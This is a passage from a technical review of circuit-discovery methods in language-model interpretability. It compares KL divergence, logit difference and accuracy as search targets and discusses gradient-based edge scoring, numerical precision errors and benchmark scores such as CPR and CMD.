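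This is partly because KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, as in the docstring model. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, the circuit still matches the model, and removing an edge raises only the "Mary" logit, by δ. The divergence then rises by about δ²/8. The search keeps the edge only if δ is above 0.68 at the higher threshold, or above 0.18 at the lower one. At the higher threshold, the search can easily remove a head that influences the output through several edges, each with a modest effect.

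The effect of removing an edge also depends on which edges the search has already removed. If earlier removals have lowered the logit of "Mary" by 1, the divergence is about 0.125 nats. Removing a negative edge that lowered the same logit by 0.5 then reduces the divergence to about 0.03. The search will drop this edge at any threshold, although it would have kept the edge if all the others were still in place.

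Conmy and colleagues considered two other rules for logit difference. One keeps an edge only if removing it moves the circuit's logit difference at least τ further from the model's. The other keeps an edge only if removing it changes the circuit's logit difference by at least τ in either direction. The table applies all three rules to invented numbers. The full model's logit difference is 3.5, τ is 0.2, and removing either edge changes the circuit's logit difference by 0.5.

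| Rule | Helpful edge, circuit at 3.5 | Negative edge, circuit at 3.5 | Helpful edge, circuit at 4.5 | Negative edge, circuit at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise logit difference | Keep | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Match the model's logit difference | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Limit each change | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The matching rule removes helpful edges whenever the circuit's value is above the model's, so the result depends heavily on the order in which the search visits the edges. During one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, sometimes below the full model's and sometimes above it. The rule that limits each change looks best in the table, but on the indirect-object task it agreed less well with the hand-written circuit than even plain maximisation did.

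Overshoot can also mislead readers when the search itself targets KL. Bian and colleagues train their circuits to have low KL divergence but then treat a higher logit difference as better. They report that their method falls behind others on the indirect-object task once circuits have more than 90 nodes, where its logit difference is around 4. Other studies report between 3.6 and 4.1 for the full model, so their method probably comes close to matching it, and the methods that score higher may be overshooting.

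ACDC can miss components for reasons unrelated to the target. Suppose two heads each supply a signal and the model needs only one of them, as in a logical OR. ACDC drops the first head because removing it doesn't change the output, then keeps the second because removing that one as well would destroy the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny model built for the purpose. Logit difference, loss and KL divergence would all lead to the same mistake.

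### Agreement with the hand-written circuits

To compare targets, Conmy and colleagues checked how well the search recovered the edges of the hand-written circuits. At each threshold, they calculated the share of these edges that the search found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it summarises the agreement. An area of 1 means perfect recovery, and random guessing normally gives 0.5.

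They also tested subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, and head importance scoring, which estimates each component's effect from a gradient and keeps the components with the largest scores. In the table, "task metric" means logit difference for the indirect-object and docstring tasks and probability difference for greater-than.

| Method and target | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
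|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC, task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork probing, KL | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork probing, task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| Head importance, KL | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| Head importance, task metric | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

ACDC agrees with the reference circuits much better using KL than using the task metric on two tasks, and barely better on the third. (According to the paper's text, the task metric is ahead on docstrings, but this is true only when the replacement values are zeros.) In contrast, the task metric gives slightly better agreement for head importance scoring on all three tasks and for subnetwork probing on two. Head importance scoring uses the absolute size of each effect, so targeting logit difference doesn't lead it to discard negative heads. This suggests that ACDC's poor results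 on the task metrics come largely from its rule for removing edges.

The type of ablation matters about as much as the target. With KL as the target, replacing activations with zeros lowers ACDC's area under the curve on the indirect-object task from 0.869 to 0.539, a larger drop than switching to logit difference causes.

The area of 0.461 is below the usual chance level of 0.5, partly because Conmy and colleagues join the points on the curve with pessimistic steps instead of straight lines. Probability difference has the worst area in the table, but searching with it also produced their best-known greater-than result, which the paper's abstract highlights. That search found 68 of the reference circuit's 262 edges (26%) and no others. A curve through this point alone would have an area of 0.26 with pessimistic steps and 0.63 with straight lines.

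The area also gives a lot of weight to circuits that nobody would use. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so wrongly including 1% of them adds about 320, more than the entire greater-than reference circuit contains. Nearly all of the horizontal axis therefore covers circuits with hundreds or thousands of wrong edges.

A more basic problem is that the reference circuits are uncertain. Researchers found them by hand using logit difference or probability difference, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. This history might bias the comparison towards the task metrics, which would make KL's advantage more impressive, but the many edges that Conmy and colleagues added by rule might bias it towards KL. For example, they added all the connections between the MLPs and the indirect-object heads. Some of the added edges may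 matter for the whole next-token distribution without affecting the choice between two names. If so, a search on KL would agree with the reference partly because of edges that nobody had tested on logit difference.

Agreement on edges is also a poor guide to whether a circuit works. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for the smallest circuit from a gradient-based search that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-written circuit. The circuit they found for the indirect-object task recovered 0% of the model's performance, and the one for greater-than recovered 51%. Conversely, circuits with different edges can work equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on new samples of a copying task, they got different edges each time but found no reliable evidence of different computations. In the four larger models, the edges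 that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried and recommend using it more widely, though they note that results vary too much between tasks for a general conclusion. The areas in the table only weakly support that recommendation. The better argument is that KL, unlike logit difference, doesn't reward ACDC for producing a circuit that outperforms the model.

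The choice of target may matter less on induction, where the task metric is the loss. Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits using KL and then measured their loss, and the search methods compared much as they did on KL. Since they scored only positions where repeating the earlier pair was correct, this is weak evidence about ordinary text.

### Scoring edges with gradients

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge it tests. Its nine-head indirect-object circuit took eight minutes on one graphics processor, but searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took hours. Attribution patching is a faster alternative that estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

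change in F ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂(input of v),

where a is the output of u on the original prompt and a′ is its output on the replacement prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass through the model give estimates for all the edges at once.

The estimate assumes that F changes in a straight line, so everything depends on its slope at the intact model. By the chain rule, this slope comes from the derivatives of F with respect to the output logits. They differ greatly between targets:

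| Target quantity | Derivative with respect to the logit of token t, at the intact model |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 for "Mary", −1 for "John", 0 for all other tokens |
| Probability difference (PD) | p(t) × (c − PD), where c is 1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones and 0 for other tokens |
| Cross-entropy loss | p(t) − 1 for the actual next token, p(t) for all others |
| KL divergence | 0 for every token |

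The last row follows from writing the log-probability under the circuit as ln q(t) = z(t) − ln Σ exp(z(s)). Only the part −Σ p(t) ln q(t) of the KL divergence depends on the circuit, and its derivative with respect to z(t) is q(t) − p(t). Before any ablation, the circuit is the full model, so q = p and these derivatives are zero, as are the gradients at every earlier component. KL divergence is at its minimum at this point, so attribution patching on KL gives every edge a score of zero, however much ablating that edge would increase the divergence.

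The loss has a milder version of the same problem because it saturates. Prompts on which the model is confident contribute little to an average of loss gradients, even if ablation would cause a large loss on them.

The zero gradient makes the head-importance results in the earlier table puzzling. Conmy and colleagues' published formula uses the gradient on the original prompt, so every component should score zero when the target is KL, yet they report areas of 0.693 to 0.805. Either they took the gradient at some other point or the scores reflect rounding errors.

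Hanna and colleagues avoid the problem with integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on which parts of an input matter to a network. They run the model on blends of the two prompts, made by mixing their token embeddings, and average the gradients over m steps:

average of ∂F/∂(input of v) at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m,

where x stands for the embeddings of the original prompt and x′ for those of the replacement. Only the last step uses the original prompt itself. On the other blends the output differs from the full model's original output, so the KL gradient isn't zero.

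The method averages gradients over five steps. If the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the original prompt, this average gives 80% of the true change, because the last gradient is zero. This doesn't affect the ranking of edges, since all the scores shrink by the same factor.

Integrated gradients also remove most of the effect of squaring. The next table shows how much removing each of three edges changes the logit of "Mary". The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, the effects are additive, and the number of integration steps is large.

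| | Change in logit of "Mary" | KL from removing the edge alone | KL score from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong helpful edge | −0.3 | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |
| Weak helpful edge | −0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 |
| Negative edge | +0.1 | 0.0013 | −0.0038 |

When we remove one edge at a time, the strong edge looks nine times as important as the weak ones, and the negative edge looks as important as the weak helpful one. Integrated gradients change all the edges together, so each edge's score is proportional to how much it changes the logit, and negative edges get the opposite sign. In this simple case, KL and logit difference would rank the edges identically. Real differences between the two targets must come from other tokens or from effects that aren't additive.

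Hanna and colleagues compared the targets on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored edges on KL or on the task's own metric, built circuits of various sizes, and measured how much of the task metric each circuit recovered. This is a more useful test than agreement with a reference circuit, and it gives the task metrics a home advantage. Most of the results are in charts, but the text describes several differences:

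- On the indirect-object task, scoring edges on logit difference by actually replacing them quickly led to circuits that recovered over 80%. Circuits from gradients levelled off at about 60%. This gap did not appear with KL.
- On a task about categories, such as "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems", integrated gradients on KL found a circuit that fully recovered the task metric with 2,000 edges. Neither circuit based on real replacements did as well.
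- To compare circuits between tasks, they took the smallest circuit for each task that recovered at least 85%. All of these came from real replacements or from integrated gradients on KL.

So circuits found with KL can do well on metrics that the search didn't use. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about the category circuit because it may have reached its high score by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. They select edges by the absolute size of their scores to make such omissions less likely, but a recovery score alone can't rule them out.

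Whatever the target, gradient methods may also miss a crucial connection, because they score edges separately before assembling a circuit. For subject–verb agreement, ordinary attribution patching scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low, and its circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, on their copying task, integrated gradients circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

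### When the computed divergence is wrong

KL divergence is more vulnerable to numerical errors than the other targets. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for Pythia-160M. In theory, softmax gives every token a positive probability, but a computer rounds very small probabilities to zero. When q(t) is rounded to zero, the ratio p(t)/q(t) involves division by zero.

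A token's probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic when its logit is about 104 below the level needed for a probability of 1. In 64-bit arithmetic the gap has to be about 745. The report of infinite values even in 64-bit arithmetic is therefore surprising, and some step may still have used lower precision. Computing ln q(t) directly as z(t) − ln Σ exp(z(s)) avoids the zero and keeps the divergence finite.

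Very small KL divergences are hard to compute accurately. When two distributions are almost identical, the positive and negative terms in the KL sum nearly cancel, and the rounding errors can be larger than what remains. Most edges in a model have tiny effects, so a circuit search computes many such values. The error rates given earlier from *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* were for FP32, the default 32-bit precision. The table adds FP16 and BF16, two 16-bit formats that save memory. A score again counts as wrong if it is negative or off by more than 10%.

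| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | True top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 19.3% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| | BF16 | 2.5% | 84.9% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 45.8% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | FP32 | 2.4% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 54.2% | 95.9% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | FP32 | 58.8% | 100% |
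| | FP16 | 81.1% | 37.5% |

For the circuits described here, Conmy and colleagues used thresholds of at least 0.00398 nats, thousands of times larger than the scores that rounding distorts in FP32. Rounding therefore can't explain why their searches on KL missed the negative heads. In FP16, rounding errors can ruin a search, as the last row shows. The docstring figures are less informative because the top 1,000 edges are most of the 1,272 that were scored.

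The share of wrong scores doesn't predict the damage to the ranking. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, BF16 had far fewer wrong scores than FP16 but recovered fewer of the top edges. Counting negative scores doesn't help much either, because in FP16 only three scores on that task were negative, although more than four fifths were wrong. Setting negative scores to zero, as is usually advised, would leave nearly all of these errors in place.

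The remedy is to work from the logits and add up terms that can't cancel. With w(t) = ln(p(t)/q(t)), the KL divergence equals

D(p, q) = Σ q(t) · (w(t)·exp(w(t)) − exp(w(t)) + 1).

Each term equals p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)) − p(t) + q(t). The extra −p(t) and +q(t) sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the total is unchanged, but no term can be negative. The code must also calculate w(t) from differences between the two models' logits, because no later formula can remove the errors in probabilities that have already been rounded. With this method, at most 0.02% of scores were wrong in any setting, and the search recovered at least 99.9% of the top edges in FP32 and FP16 and 97.6% in BF16.

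Rounding can also cause standard code to return a tiny nonzero KL gradient when two copies of a network are identical, instead of the exact zero described in the previous subsection. A search that ranked edges by this gradient would produce a normal-looking list whose order came from rounding error.

Although KL caused numerical trouble, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that experiments with it gave qualitatively the same results as those with logit and probability difference. The paper's main findings are that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and that extreme scores on single prompts mostly occur where the model's preference is weak. It includes no KL figures, so the reported agreement covers these general findings and not the particular edges each target selects.

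### Searching for the smallest circuit that reaches a given score

Researchers can set a target score for the finished circuit and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it, instead of fixing a threshold for each edge. This makes sizes easier to compare, but a small circuit can reach the target by luck. On one subject–verb prompt in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a circuit of 31 edges recovered the model's behaviour with an error of 27%, but adding more edges raised the error to about 8,000%. The paper therefore suggests judging each size by the worst error among circuits of that size or larger.

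If the fixed score is a loss, it matters which tokens the loss covers. To reach a full next-token loss of 0.2 nats on a prompt, a circuit must give the right answer a probability of at least 0.82. If the loss compares only two candidate answers, the circuit only needs a logit difference of 1.51 between them to reach 0.2 nats. It could do this while giving the two candidates a combined probability of 1%, and its full next-token loss would then be 4.81 nats.

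Two tasks for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers illustrate the difference. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained these models on code with many of their weights forced to zero, and found that this made the circuits for individual tasks smaller. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the models for two tasks in Python code:

- **Closing a string.** The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The target is the logit difference between the two closing tokens, so a circuit can reach any chosen value while giving both tokens almost no probability.
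- **Continuing after "else" or "elif".** After "else" the right token is a colon with a line break, and after "elif" any other token counts as right. The target is probability difference, and the two sets of answers cover the whole vocabulary. After "else" it equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the right token. Fixing it on a prompt therefore also fixes the full next-token loss.

Smaller circuits were not more general. In the sparser models, circuits for different templates of the same task shared more edges, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may only mean that the same components are used for several tasks. A circuit's size at a fixed score therefore doesn't show whether the model has a single mechanism for the task.

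## Larger models: when the top answer stays but the margin shrinks

An ablation can remove most of the right answer's lead while the same token still comes first. Top-answer accuracy then hardly changes, and a researcher who reports only accuracy would conclude that the ablated heads do nothing. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) describes two such cases in models several times larger than GPT-2 small.

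### Three models with a billion active parameters

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks, including indirect objects and greater-than. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion of them for each token.

For each task, Xu chose heads by where they attend. The S-inhibition candidates, for instance, attend from the last position much more to the subject's name than to the indirect object's. Xu then replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages over the batch and left the rest of the model intact. This tests how much the model depends on these heads, whereas the faithfulness scores in earlier sections test whether a circuit can do the task with everything else ablated.

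| Model and task | Heads ablated | Top-answer accuracy | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, indirect object | 8.2, 11.13, 13.1, 13.2, 13.5 (attend to the subject) | 58.6% → 59.2% | 3.95 → 0.95 |
| OLMo, greater-than | 2.7, 2.11, 4.12, 8.1, 12.8 (attend to the start year) | 99.6% → 99.0% | 5.0 → 3.0 |

With 500 prompts per task, each change in accuracy is a net change of three prompts. The pattern is not general, because ablating the five heads in Pythia that attend most to the start year lowers greater-than accuracy by 69 points.

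In OLMoE, the right name goes from about 52 times as likely as the wrong one to 2.6 times as likely. If every prompt had these average values and the combined probability of the two names stayed the same, the loss would rise by 0.31 nats.

Accuracy misses the shrinking margin because here it depends mainly on whether the model ranks any name first. The intact OLMoE ranks the right name above the subject's on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% it ranks a function word or punctuation mark above both. Ablating its previous-token heads raises accuracy by 26 points. Nearly all of that gain must come from names overtaking other tokens, since the subject's name was almost never ahead of the right one.

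Xu concludes that name movers determine the top answer in OLMoE while S-inhibition heads set the margin, because ablating five name movers lowers accuracy by 18 points. The numbers also fit a simpler account in which name movers raise the right name against every other token and S-inhibition heads mainly affect the gap between the two names. After the S-inhibition heads are removed, the right name stays on top on 59% of prompts, not on nearly every prompt as Xu writes. A net change of three prompts could also result from losing many prompts to the subject's name and winning back about as many from function words.

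As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. For the S-inhibition test, these ablations lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The table of controls covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in logit difference is specific to the chosen heads.

Xu's finding that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts also conflicts with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that it did so on more than 99% of very similar prompts. Xu's paper shows the prompt with a space at the end. If the models received that space, it could explain the discrepancy, because GPT-2's tokens for names normally include the space before them. The space might also have made function words more likely in OLMoE.

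The greater-than case has a different explanation. Any later year counts as correct, so accuracy can stay near 100% while the model's preference for later years weakens considerably. Xu's logit difference is the mean logit of the later years minus the mean logit of the earlier ones, which avoids the unequal set sizes in Zhang and Nanda's version. But the mean gives every year the same weight, however unlikely it is, so a smaller difference can reflect a large change in the model's predictions or almost none. For example, if earlier years had a total probability of 0.1%, raising all their logits by 1.98 would increase that total only to 0.7%, with a KL divergence of about 0.004 nats.

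The two quantities can also disagree about which heads matter more. For greater-than in OLMoE, Xu compared two sets:

| Heads ablated in OLMoE | Change in accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Eight previous-token heads | −6.0 points | −2.21 |
| Five heads that attend to the start year | −4.6 points | −2.33 |

Xu takes the first row as evidence that OLMoE relies on its previous-token heads for this behaviour, but the other five heads matter slightly more by logit difference. The gaps, seven prompts and 0.12 logits, are too small to settle the question.

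Xu recommends that studies of this kind report the changes in accuracy and logit difference together, ideally with a divergence between the full output distributions. Xu's own study doesn't include that divergence, and Xu lists this as a limitation.

### Circuits selected on accuracy

Accuracy can also decide which circuit a researcher ends up with. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains models so that a behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. Starting from the full graph, each round has four steps:

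1. Rank the remaining edges with integrated gradients.
2. Cut the weakest, at first 30% of them, by giving them values from a prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to lower the KL divergence between the original model's output and the reduced graph's.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy is within 5 points of the full graph's and perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

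The reported circuit is the smallest that passes. Across four tasks and eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with four billion parameters, these circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than circuits found with integrated gradients in the unmodified models.

The accuracy measure in step 4 is more lenient than Xu's because the right answer only has to outrank a short list of alternatives. For indirect objects, the only alternative is the subject's name. OLMoE would score 99.6% on this measure instead of 58.6%.

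With two candidates, a prompt counts as correct whenever the logit difference is above zero, whether it is 0.1 or 4. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) computes accuracy this way, turning positive scores into 1 and all others into 0, though it also reports KL divergence. A search for the smallest circuit that passes such a test can keep removing edges that contribute to the right answer's margin, as long as few prompts go from correct to incorrect.

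Senthil Kumar checked the margin separately, on circuits from an earlier set of runs that treated each attention layer as one component. The circuits recovered a median share of 0.95 of the full model's logit difference, with the fully ablated model as the baseline. The text gives a range of 0.53 to 1.25, but the lowest value in the table is 0.57.

For induction and docstrings, which account for half of these figures, Senthil Kumar used the logit of the right answer alone instead of a logit difference. That logit can change when all the logits shift together. The next table shows some of the circuits for the other two tasks.

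| Task and model | Accuracy | Share of logit difference | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 96% | 58% | 0.079 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-3B | 95.5% | 58% | 0.067 |
| Indirect object, Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5% | 57% | 0.153 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 95% | 0.217 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-3-1B | 99.5% | 123% | 0.118 |
| Verb agreement, Qwen3-1.7B | 79% | 108% | 0.327 |
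| Verb agreement, Gemma-3-1B | 75% | 90% | 0.533 |

The first three circuits pick the right name on about 95% of prompts but lose over 40% of the margin. If the full model's logit difference were 4, a circuit that kept 58% of it would make the right name 10 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 55 times in the full model. The recovery figure measures this loss, which is not part of the selection rule.

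The share of the margin a circuit recovers doesn't predict its KL divergence. The GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B circuits have the lowest divergences in the table despite their poor recovery, probably because the wrong name had little probability to begin with. The Llama-3.2-1B circuit recovers 95% of the margin but has about three times their divergence.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while the circuit and the model make different mistakes. The Qwen3-1.7B circuit for verb agreement chooses the same verb as the original model on only 80% of prompts. Each prompt has two options, so when the circuit and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the original model's accuracy was 76%, as in the main experiments, then only the circuit was right on about 11.5% of prompts and only the model was right on about 8.5%, which makes the circuit's accuracy just 3 points higher.

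A median recovery close to 1 doesn't mean that each circuit's recovery is close to 1, because circuits that overshoot balance circuits that fall short. Among the 16 circuits scored on an actual logit difference, the median recovery is 0.93, but the average gap from 1 is 0.175.

### The benchmark's two scores

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, partly separates these two kinds of error. Both of its scores come from plotting f, the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers, against circuit size. The performance ratio (CPR, higher is better) is the area under that curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD, lower is better) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1.

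*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* explains that the benchmark measures circuit size in weighted edges so that it can compare circuits made of different parts. An included component counts as all its outgoing edges, and an included neuron counts as a proportional fraction of its component's outgoing edges. The benchmark approximates the two areas with sums over a few tested sizes.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the ablated model 0. Two search methods each produce circuits with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the edges:

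| | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, logit difference | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | | |
| Method A, f | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| Method B, logit difference | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 | | |
| Method B, f | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.20 |

With equal steps, CPR is the average of f and CMD is the average distance of f from 1. Method B's circuits score higher than the full model at two sizes, perhaps because they leave out negative heads. Each overshoot raises CPR relative to a perfect match and adds the same amount to CMD. Method B therefore does better than method A on CPR but worse on CMD, even though its smallest circuit is much closer to the model than method A's.

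The shared task's organisers suggest CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including behaviour nobody wants. Together the scores also reveal how much overshoot there was:

area above the line f = 1 = (CPR + CMD − 1) / 2.

This is zero for method A and 0.175 for method B. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) reports both scores for Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B on three tasks. The formula gives an overshoot of at most 0.02 for every entry but one. That entry, a CPR of 1.50 with a CMD of 0.00, must be an error, because a CPR of 1.50 requires a CMD of at least 0.50.

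Most of the scores for these two models look excellent, but circuits small enough for a person to study may barely affect them. On indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, their method has a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.02. If circuit size runs on a linear scale from nothing to the full model, small circuits make up very little of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% of the edges and everything above it would still have a CPR of 0.98 and a CMD of 0.02.

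Both scores depend only on the answer tokens, because f comes from a logit difference. Circuit A in the earlier example matched the full model's logit difference while making both names far less likely. A method that produced such circuits at every size would have a perfect CPR of 1 and a perfect CMD of 0. CMD also doesn't detect errors that cancel when the logit difference is averaged across prompts.

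The formulas would also work with another quantity as f. If f were a KL score like the one in *MechRL*, which can't exceed 1, CMD would always equal 1 − CPR. One number would then be enough, and it would cover every token, but it would no longer show whether a circuit did the task better or worse than the model.

A ratio like f can also become unreliable when ablation barely changes the score. In an example from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on one variant of a task, so the denominator of f was close to zero. Two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could then differ by about 122 percentage points because they used different samples of test prompts.

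### Scores on the whole distribution

There is little evidence on how well circuits in models of this size reproduce the full next-token distribution, and most of it comes from Senthil Kumar. In the main experiments, which treated every attention head separately, the circuits' median KL divergence from the original model was 0.215 nats over 96 runs. A circuit with that divergence gives tokens sampled from the original model about 81% of their original probability, as a geometric mean. The circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of prompts.

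The median divergence from the full model with its adapter was 0.048 nats for indirect objects, 0.081 for induction, 0.089 for docstrings and 0.254 for verb agreement.

These figures probably make circuits in general look better than they are. The adapter was trained to minimise the same KL divergence, which gave these circuits an advantage that circuits in unmodified models don't have. Senthil Kumar also gives no divergence for the fully ablated models, so we can't convert the figures into a percentage explained.

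On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar compared a condensed circuit with one from the unmodified model, matching them at 95% accuracy.

| | Condensed circuit | Circuit in the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| KL from original model (nats) | 0.056 | 0.50 |

The divergences differ by a factor of nine at the same accuracy, which is strong evidence that accuracy doesn't determine how well a circuit matches the whole distribution. It is weaker evidence that the condensed circuit explains GPT-2 better, because only that circuit was trained to match GPT-2's output. Senthil Kumar doesn't report the same comparison for the larger models.

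The closest figure for unmodified models is the 0.50 nats that Bayat Makou and colleagues' search reached on a copying task in the largest of their five Pythia models. This figure also lacks a fully ablated baseline.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports top-answer agreement and KL divergence for models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These figures compare each original model with a whole replacement model, in which trained components called transcoders stand in for the MLPs, before anyone selects a circuit from it. The smallest replacement model gives the original's top token 98.7% of the time. The KL divergence covers only the 100 highest logits.

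Xu's experiments could supply some of the missing evidence cheaply, because the same ablated runs would also yield the KL divergence.
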